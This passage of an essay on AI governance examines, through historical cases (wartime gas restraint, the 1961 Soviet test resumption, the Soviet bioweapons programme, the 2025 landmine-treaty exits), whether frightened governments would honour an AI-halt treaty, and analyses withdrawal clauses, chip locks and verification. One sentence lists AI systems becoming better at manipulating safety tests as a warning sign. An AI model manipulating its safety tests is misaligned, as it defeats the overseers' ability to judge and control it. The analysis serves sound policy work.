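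Some German evidence supports this. When Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make more of them than Germany could. Ambros was wrong, but his answer made Hitler more cautious. In a race to superintelligence, overestimating a rival would more likely make a government less cautious, because waiting would look more dangerous.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later testified that the Nazi official Robert Ley urged the use of gas in the last months of the war. Speer said the army thought the idea insane, because Allied bombers could have retaliated by gassing unprotected German cities. He was on trial for his life and keen to appear reasonable, but the military logic is sound. By then the German air force could also deliver very little gas to Britain. Germany therefore had reason for restraint both because it feared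 retaliation and because its own capacity to attack was weak, and the records do not show how much each contributed.

In February 1945, Hitler was considering whether to renounce Germany's international agreements on the conduct of war. General Alfred Jodl's operations staff advised against it in a memorandum that prosecutors later used at Nuremberg. They argued that Germany had made a mistake in 1914 by admitting fault for the march through Belgium, and that it should not appear guilty before the outside world again. They also wrote that Germany could keep breaking the rules and pretend the breaches were accidental. Even in a state close to destruction, these officials thought about reputation, but they treated it as a reason to break the rules secretly rather than openly.

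Outsiders tried to strengthen the threat of retaliation. In April 1943 Churchill heard a rumour that Germany would use gas against Soviet troops, and he offered Stalin a renewed public warning that Britain would respond at once (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). President Roosevelt thought an added American warning would not be useful just then, according to Dunn's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1943). An ally with its own means of responding can thus protect a state that can no longer respond itself. Under an AI halt, similar protection would require a third country that could resume frontier training quickly, and few countries could.

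### The Soviet return to nuclear testing, 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government made its own public statement about the pause, and there was no treaty or inspections. President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960.

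On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. It set off about 50 explosions that autumn, including the largest in history. *Approaches toward world peace* argues that the speed of the series proves Moscow had been preparing for many months while it claimed to be negotiating in good faith. The Soviet Union thus prepared in secret for an open breach. That April, American intelligence had examined whether it had also tested in secret during the pause.

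The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that the West was threatening war over his proposal for a German peace treaty, and that his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart" (Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). The crisis over Berlin was real, and East Germany had begun building the Wall there on 13 August. The CIA (1961) concluded that Berlin had almost certainly played a major part in the decision to resume testing then, but it saw the tests mainly as a way to frighten the West into concessions. The Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and wanted better warheads for them. This was a serious military disadvantage, but there is little sign that Khrushchev thought his country would perish if it waited another year to test.

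The physicist Andrei Sakharov raised reciprocity and reputation with Khrushchev in July 1961, in a note arguing that new nuclear tests would help the United States more than the Soviet Union and would endanger the test-ban talks. Khrushchev replied at length, in front of the other guests at a dinner, that scientists should leave such questions to politicians. He had evidently considered the consequences and accepted them.

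At first the reputational damage looked heavy. The broadcaster Edward R. Murrow, who ran the American government's information agency, told President Kennedy that all foreign press comment received from outside the communist bloc was hostile. His *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* highlighted *Borba*, the official newspaper of communist Yugoslavia, which had written that Moscow's reasons did not justify its decision.

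The leaders of the non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, met in Belgrade on the day the tests began. Many in the West expected them to condemn the Soviet Union, but the Yugoslav president, Josip Broz Tito, said he could understand the Soviet reasons and was more surprised by the timing. The conference sent Kennedy and Khrushchev similar appeals to negotiate. A pamphlet on the meeting, *Belgrade The Conference of Non aligned States*, calls this a "curious and dismaying double standard", though it also tries to explain it.

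The US State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) said that Soviet leaders had almost certainly expected a bad reaction but might also have expected frightened neutrals to press for talks. The pressure would fall mostly on the United States, because it was more sensitive to public opinion. If a state broke an AI halt, third countries that feared a race might likewise try harder to restrain the other party, because it would be more likely to listen.

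The American response was fast but limited. The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" and said it had complete confidence in the American stockpile. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, which Khrushchev rejected. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. American atmospheric tests resumed only in April 1962.

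The titles of memoranda in the US State Department's *August 1961* document list show that American officials were already discussing a resumption of nuclear testing before the Soviet announcement. Khrushchev could therefore have believed that the pause was about to end anyway and that he would lose little by ending it first. He gained some months of atmospheric testing before the United States resumed its own atmospheric tests. But Kennedy could accept that delay, because nothing the Soviet Union learned in those months could have disarmed the United States.

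The breach made the United States less trusting. In March 1962 Kennedy said he knew enough about secret preparations "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Yet on 5 August 1963, less than two years after the breach, the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no inspections either, but it required very little trust because each side could detect such tests from a distance. The document collection by Burr and Montford (2003) traces the pressures for testing on both sides that ended the moratorium and then shaped this treaty.

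### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held its official copies, and was expanding its own weapons programme as it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

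Soviet leaders probably did not see this as a question of survival, since they already had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an invasion. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history, that many Soviet officials refused to believe President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. American intelligence had encouraged this disbelief by feeding false information to Soviet agents. But Soviet biologists also wanted money to catch up with the West in genetics, and promising new weapons was a good way to get it.

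Secrecy shielded the Soviet Union from consequences for about fifteen years and limited them after that. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Proof came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

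Even then the American and British governments complained in private. As David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), they were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over Germany and large cuts in other weapons, and did not want to weaken him at home. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had come from military work, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories. Other governments presumably trusted Russian promises less afterwards, though in the 1990s they had many other reasons for distrust.

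Reciprocity would have been a weak deterrent here even without secrecy. The United States had given up biological weapons partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal, and it had no wish to restart when it discovered the breach. The Soviet public could not punish anyone for a programme it had never heard of. All three deterrents were therefore weak, and the Soviet Union did not need a strong motive to cheat. A government might likewise cheat on a poorly verified AI halt out of habit, suspicion or the ambitions of its scientists, even without an emergency.

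Large AI training runs should be harder to hide than fermenters, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was also large, and foreign intelligence services saw some of its buildings from above for years without being able to tell what was happening inside. They could have the same trouble with a commercial data centre.

### Leaving the landmine convention, 2025

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined it when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April.

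| Country | Vote in parliament (for–against) | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 413–15 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The ministers gave a general reason, that military threats to the NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" (Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025)). Lithuania's foreign minister went further and called Putin's Russia the greatest long-term "existential threat to Europe", according to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*. All five countries have been wholly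 or partly under Russian or Soviet rule, so this language is easier to believe from them than from a superpower.

Still, factors other than survival also mattered. On the day of the joint recommendation, Estonia's defence minister said that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, and that the region should act together (Euronews, 2025). Estonia seems to have left partly out of solidarity and partly to send Russia a signal. The Swedish defence research agency's report on Finland, FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, puts most weight on lessons from the war in Ukraine about Russian tactics, but also lists political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic conditions.

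All five governments withdrew lawfully. The convention requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that the five wanted to leave while they still lawfully could. Ukraine, already at war, could not. It told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in December.

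These governments held public votes, explained their reasons, gave notice and waited, when they could have bought mines in secret or ignored the treaty once they were attacked. This suggests that they cared about a reputation for keeping to the rules as well as about survival. Following the rules was also convenient, because a six-month delay carried little risk while Russia was busy in Ukraine. A government that thought its rival would reach superintelligence within six months could not safely wait that long.

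They had no reciprocal restraint to lose, because Russia had never joined the convention and was already using mines in Ukraine. Their leaders also faced little punishment at home. Parliamentary votes are only indirect evidence of public opinion, but the majorities were so large that a voter angry about the exit would have had trouble finding a large party to support instead.

The reaction abroad has been critical but mild. The members' meeting in December 2025 expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this wording too weak. Canada, which had led the campaign for the treaty and has troops in Latvia, regretted the exits but blamed them on Russia. The demining charity MAG objected but acknowledged the five countries' "legitimate fears".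 More than a hundred Nobel laureates had signed an appeal, which campaigners presented to the convention's president in June 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

The leniency is unsurprising because the United States, the most important ally of all five, had never joined the treaty and was loosening its own rules on mines that December. The main practical drawback so far may be friction with Sweden, which still belongs to the treaty and interprets it strictly. FOI expects this to complicate Sweden's close military cooperation with Finland.

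The reaction could become harsher as the mines appear. In October 2026 a Finnish officer said the army was preparing to buy a million of them, with production to start by 2028. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reported that opponents of the Finnish and Polish purchases had sent a letter of protest to recipients including the UN secretary-general, EU officials and foreign ministers. As of early December the convention still had 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and no other country had followed the five in leaving.

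In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. Leaders from 20 countries, including Estonia and Latvia, had joined when they published it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Norway remains in the landmine convention, but its government evidently did not see Finland's exit as a reason to avoid a new joint project. But an appeal is much less than a treaty, and the loss of later cooperation that Schmidt measured took years to develop.

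Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, sees a deeper problem for the appeal. Stubb justified leaving the landmine ban by pointing to Russia, which had stayed outside it, and any country asked to limit its AI could point to a rival outside the agreement in the same way. The comparison fits a rival that hasn't joined the treaty. It fits less well if both rivals have joined and one suspects the other of cheating, because leaving would then free the other from its limits too.

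### How the law treats a plea of survival

International law now rejects Bethmann Hollweg's claim that necessity knows no law. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may plead necessity only if breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the state helped to bring about the danger, or if the obligation itself excludes the plea. Germany's plea in 1914 would fail at least two of these tests, because Germany had helped to start the war and deprived Belgium of its independence for four years.

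Courts apply the necessity rule strictly. Hungary invoked it after stopping work on dams it had agreed to build on the Danube, because it feared for its water supply. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the water supply was an essential interest, but found the danger too uncertain and too distant, and held that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. The court also said that necessity can excuse a state for not carrying out a treaty but cannot end the treaty, so the duty to comply returns when the emergency is over.

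A government that resumed AI training could argue that its independence was an essential interest. It would have more trouble showing that the danger was certain enough, or that it had no alternative, such as demanding an inspection. Other countries could reply that frontier training after a danger sign threatened their own essential interest in not losing control of AI. Ukraine made a related plea, that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Delval and Rogers object that the landmine convention exists to restrain states in war, so the outbreak of a war is a poor reason to suspend it. The same objection would apply to an AI halt, because its parties would have signed knowing that their rivals might be tempted to race.

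The strongest legal support for a survival exception comes from the same court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it said it could not decide whether this still held in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote decided it.

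The court said only that it could not tell what the law required in one extreme case, not that a state in mortal danger may break the law. The question was about using a weapon in self-defence, not about leaving a treaty, and an advisory opinion is not binding. But lawyers for a government that claimed its survival was at stake would certainly quote it.

### How far the cases apply to an AI race

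These five cases cannot show how often frightened governments break their promises. They are famous mostly because somebody broke or left an agreement, and governments that were afraid but quietly complied leave less for historians to write about. Suppose frightened governments reneged 10 times and complied 30 times. If historians noticed 8 of the 10 breaches but only 3 of the 30 cases of compliance, the rate of reneging in the historical record would be 73 per cent, when the true rate was 25 per cent.

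Even a few cases can disprove the strongest version of the survival argument, which implies that leaders in mortal danger give no weight to their standing abroad. Jodl's memorandum of 1945 is a counterexample. Cases in which reputation alone kept a frightened government to its word are harder to find. France's decision in 1912 comes closest, but its leaders feared losing British military help, and they were not yet at war.

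All five differ from an AI race in ways that could make compliance with a halt either more or less likely.

| Case | Main difference from an AI race | Compliance with an AI halt might be |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914 | The victim was a small third country that could not threaten Germany with much in return | More likely, because the rival could resume training |
| Poison gas, 1939–45 | Using gas first could not win the war | Less likely, if leaders expect the first superintelligence to be decisive |
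| Nuclear tests, 1961 | Both sides already had enough weapons to deter the other, and tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect | Less likely, because cheating could be more dangerous and harder to see |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | The treaty had no inspections, and the injured party did not want the weapons | More likely with good verification, otherwise uncertain |
| Landmines, 2025 | The feared enemy was outside the treaty, and mines work mainly for defence | More likely, because an exit would release the rival too |

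None of the leaders in the table expected their own weapons or forces to turn against them. This is the most important difference from AI, and the table omits it because it applies to every row. Bethmann Hollweg did not think his army might turn on Germany, and Khrushchev did not expect his bombs to act against his orders. A leader who resumed AI training after a danger sign would be taking that kind of risk, and there is no good historical evidence of how much it would weigh against the fear of a rival.

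## What treaty terms can add when reputation is too weak

Negotiators of arms control treaties know that a government may one day be frightened enough to want to leave, so they usually include a supreme interests clause. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, for example, allowed the United States or the Soviet Union to withdraw with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing state had to tell the other side what the events were, but the other side could not overrule its judgement.

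### Why states agree to exits

A government risks less by joining a treaty it can leave if things turn out badly, so more states will join, and they may accept stricter limits, as Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). But if leaving is too easy, members will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will put less effort into an agreement that may not last. Some states won't sign a treaty that is too hard to leave, and those that do may break it when compliance becomes more burdensome.

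Helfer thinks a lawful exit may do very little harm to a state's reputation, especially if the state can point to a change that nobody foresaw. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, neither of which had worried the negotiators in 1972. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia.

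Leaving a treaty looks much worse if a state has already benefited from its partners' compliance and leaves before its own turn to comply. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a country can build civilian nuclear facilities with other members' help, withdraw with 90 days' notice, and then use them to make weapons. Helfer thinks that leaving this way hurts a state's reputation about as much as a breach would. Under an AI halt, a government could similarly fill its data centres with chips for permitted uses and then withdraw.

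### When the danger sign is also the emergency

A supreme interests clause fits a conditional AI halt badly, because the event that starts the halt could also be the excuse for leaving it. A danger sign would suggest that superintelligence was close, so a government that feared its rival would have more reason to worry. The event would be extraordinary and related to the subject of the treaty, so a government could give notice of withdrawal the same week and stay within the clause's terms.

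The parties could agree that the danger sign is not grounds for withdrawal, since it is the situation they signed the treaty to deal with. They could also list valid grounds, such as inspectors finding that another party is still training. A government could still claim that something else had endangered it, but allies and voters could question that claim more easily.

An earlier trigger for the halt might also help. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes slowing or pausing development when agreed warning signs appear, such as when AI systems take over a rapidly growing part of AI research or become better at manipulating safety tests. Superintelligence would then seem further away when the halt began, so leaving the treaty would seem less urgent. By contrast, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* recommends limits that apply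 only once models get too close to being able to cause global threats, which is when governments would be most tempted to race. But early warning signs are more ambiguous, so a government that disliked the halt could more easily deny that it should have started.

### MIRI's withdrawal article

MIRI has published two versions of a draft treaty against superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) sets up a global agency with a 15-member executive council, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States and China in charge. The withdrawal articles are almost identical. Both contain a supreme interests clause, but a party that uses it must give 12 months' notice and prove during that time that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it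 leaves.

A state leaving the treaty must give up its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, or disable them permanently under supervision. Even after it has left, the remaining members may take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

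The rule on chips closes the loophole that the NPT left open. MIRI knows of no withdrawal clause that goes so far, but some investment treaties set a milder precedent by protecting existing investments for ten years after a state leaves. A state that left on MIRI's terms would have nothing to race with, so G, its gain from reneging, would be close to zero. A government that wanted to resume training would have to breach the treaty instead, as we would expect from Helfer's argument about very hard exits. The article's main benefit is probably that a state could not use its notice period as cover while it prepared to race. If it refused to hand over its chips, the other states would know that it planned to race.

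The provision for Protective Actions has a legal weakness. Members promise not to treat such an action as aggression, but a state that has left the treaty is no longer bound by this promise and could treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war. The threat of penalties might not keep a state in the treaty either. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, and that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

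### Would a frightened government serve out its notice?

The United States waited out the six-month notice period before leaving the ABM Treaty, as did the five countries that left the landmine convention. None of these governments expected disaster within that period. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. Ten years later it said it had to wait only one more day. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations, but suspended its obligations immediately. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

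A notice period matters much less when one state accuses another of cheating, because the law on material breach gives the accuser a separate argument for suspending the treaty. The government in the opening example would be making this accusation. It might also be unable to wait 12 months, because in Gan's model, once the pause has lasted a year, the time available to respond to a breakout is less than nine months.

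A notice period for withdrawal could still restrain a government that suspected its partner of cheating but wasn't sure. The partner would have time to answer the accusation or admit inspectors. It could also give notice on the same day, so neither side would gain a head start by leaving lawfully.

### A shorter notice and a fixed end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for relaxing or ending limits on AI training. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed has a specific test for when it has achieved its purpose and the whole treaty can end. This is a serious gap for an AI halt, because a government that thought the danger had passed might have no way to leave except emergency withdrawal.

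| | MIRI's drafts | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Reason for individual withdrawal | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a departing state | Surrendered or disabled | No special rule |

During the five-year halt, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date might make the halt easier for a nervous government to tolerate. But as the date approached, companies would prepare to restart, and the threat to end cooperation would deter much less if everyone expected cooperation to end anyway.

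Finke rates the extraordinary events clause low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks the real danger from AI, and on how easily others can verify that its condition has been met. It rates high only on preserving sovereignty. Finke would still include it because a country outside the agreement might catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with four months' notice the members could leave in time to stay ahead of such a country.

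Without such an outsider, Finke would omit the clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which no party could leave before the end of 1936, was relatively successful. That treaty's record is only modestly encouraging, since some parties violated it and Japan ended it at the first opportunity. Finke's argument also doesn't cover a government that fears a rival that is also a member.

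Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's hardware and concludes that reputation would then be their main reason to comply. But reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and Finke is unsure that they will.

### Terms that make a breach more costly

A breach damages a state's reputation most when nobody can plausibly deny it. MIRI's drafts therefore set limits that inspectors can check by counting. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require all clusters of more than 16 chips to be in monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of 17 H100s would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, so inspectors would not have to judge how dangerous a model was, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require.

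Third countries will also want the finding to come from someone other than the accuser. In the US-China version, the executive council would begin with only those two members and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, would have to act unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and presumably a finding against itself. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious but leave the facts in dispute. In the global version, a majority of the council could order an inspection. The inspection's findings would be more credible, but the two superpowers would have to accept that smaller states could outvote them.

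Domestic law could raise audience costs. Both drafts require each party to penalise prohibited research at home. An American president can probably leave a treaty without Congress but cannot repeal a statute, so a president who wanted companies to resume training lawfully would have to ask Congress for a vote and defend the evidence in public. Congress could also restrict withdrawal from the treaty, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. China's legislature would be a much weaker obstacle, because the Communist Party controls it.

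A public pledge to leave the treaty only on evidence that inspectors had confirmed would also make it harder for a president to use secret intelligence as an excuse to withdraw.

Reciprocity depends on how long the other side has to respond, and the limit on hidden chips gives it more time. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a training run of C operations on n chips takes C / (n × 4.95 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

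| Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A government that hid 10,000 chips would need almost eight months for the larger run, which gives foreign intelligence a reasonable chance of finding them. Better algorithms would shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of unrestricted research, the same chips could reach the same capability in less than four weeks. Both drafts therefore restrict research as well as hardware, although a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a data centre.

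Inspectors with physical access to known data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They could also check that the chips are in small groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. A government planning a breakout in a declared data centre would have to rewire it in front of the cameras. Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart discuss need years of development.

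### Locks, kill switches and chips held abroad

Under the terms described so far, a government could still resume training if it was willing to accept the consequences. Physical barriers would prevent this, at least for a time, so they lower G instead of raising R, P or A. If Anyone Builds It mentions three options but leaves them out of its draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres. Manufacturers could build AI chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Or states could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty.

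Suppose every large cluster needed a new licence each month from both Washington and Beijing. If either government resumed training, the other would stop signing its licences, and the first government's chips would soon be useless. The government in the earlier example expected reneging to cut its risk of ruin from 30 to 8 per cent. It could no longer get that reduction by reneging, so it would probably stay in the treaty even if it did not care about its reputation.

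Each side would have to be confident that the other had not built a secret way around the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and shutting the device down if their outputs ever differ. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, though both would have to trust the part that compares them. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they test a share p of all devices and n of them are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is

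1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 5,000. These figures assume that the test always recognises a compromised device.

Locks on new chips don't affect the millions already in use. A state also physically holds the chips on its territory, and its engineers could spend the years of a halt learning to remove the locks. Keeping the chips abroad avoids this problem, but the host country might not dare to seize American property at China's request, or Chinese property at America's.

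Scher and colleagues consider the more drastic alternative of decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to stop it. Scher and colleagues chose to let existing chips keep running to preserve the benefits of current AI, but they acknowledge the concern that this may leave too little time to stop a breakout.

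### Intrusion, false alarms and refusal to join

Strong verification would be very intrusive. MIRI's US-China draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, interviews with researchers, and foreign auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak and that a government could abuse its new powers over chips and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. A government could also use a kill switch as a weapon in disputes unrelated to AI, by threatening to disable the data centres that a rival's hospitals and banks rely on.

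False alarms would be common if cheating was rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases when it is and 5 per cent when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance of cheating is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

A second, independent check with the same accuracy would raise this to about 94 per cent if it also came back positive. Resuming training or shutting off the other side's chips after a single alarm would therefore be reckless. MIRI's drafts leave some time for checking. In the US-China version, an accused state has five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council orders an inspection. Governments might not wait that long. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that when trust is low, one side may mistake a technical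 failure for a deliberate act.

States may also refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave. Chinese officials would need to be persuaded that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back", as a column in Jewish World Review puts it, and a lock that the United States could refuse to renew would do little to reassure them. Americans would object to giving up their lead, which Scher and colleagues concede their agreement would do.

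The earlier example shows how a lock might affect a government's decision to join. In an emergency, that government expected to lose 30 by complying and 12.6 by reneging, so a lock that kept it in the treaty would leave it 17.4 worse off. If it saw a 20 per cent chance of such an emergency, its expected loss from the lock would be about 3.5, and it would refuse a treaty that was otherwise worth only 3 to it. But the lock would also restrain its rival. If this cut the chance of an emergency to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall to about 0.9, and the government would sign. Each side's decision therefore depends largely on whether it believes the lock will work on the other's chips.

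### Can an agreement work without trust?

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the first workable AI pact should be "designed for a world without trust". The United States and China disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of its own systems. They therefore need to agree only on when to slow down or stop, and to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is in each side's interest. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible but also unnecessary.

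In May, Wagman (2026) called for help from people experienced in turning shared risks into binding commitments between parties that distrust each other. Wagman's own experience includes the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and has its members assess one another. Banks are wary of countries on its blacklist, so even governments that dislike the standards have a reason to meet them. But this pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign banks. The blacklist has included Iran and North Korea, but never the United States or China.

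Others think some trust has to come first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends holding regular exchanges between technical experts, and discussing red lines only after these have restored "a minimum level of trust".

A deeper objection is that enforcement depends on promises too. Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the government keeps its promise to admit them, and chips held abroad are a safeguard only if the host country keeps its word. Penalties depend on other states' willingness to impose them. Helfer describes American laws that authorised trade sanctions against countries that defied international whaling rules. When Helfer wrote, the United States had never imposed these sanctions over whaling, because its wider relations with countries such as Japan and Russia mattered more. If the United States would not risk those relations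 to enforce whaling rules, smaller countries might well hesitate to punish the United States or China over a disputed training run.

A well-designed treaty can replace one big promise with many small ones, although this objection is right that no treaty can do without promises. A government that intended to break out would first have to turn away an inspector, disconnect a camera or let a licence lapse. It would have gained almost nothing by then, and the other members would still have time to respond. They would need to take that first step seriously, even though it might look like a petty dispute over access.
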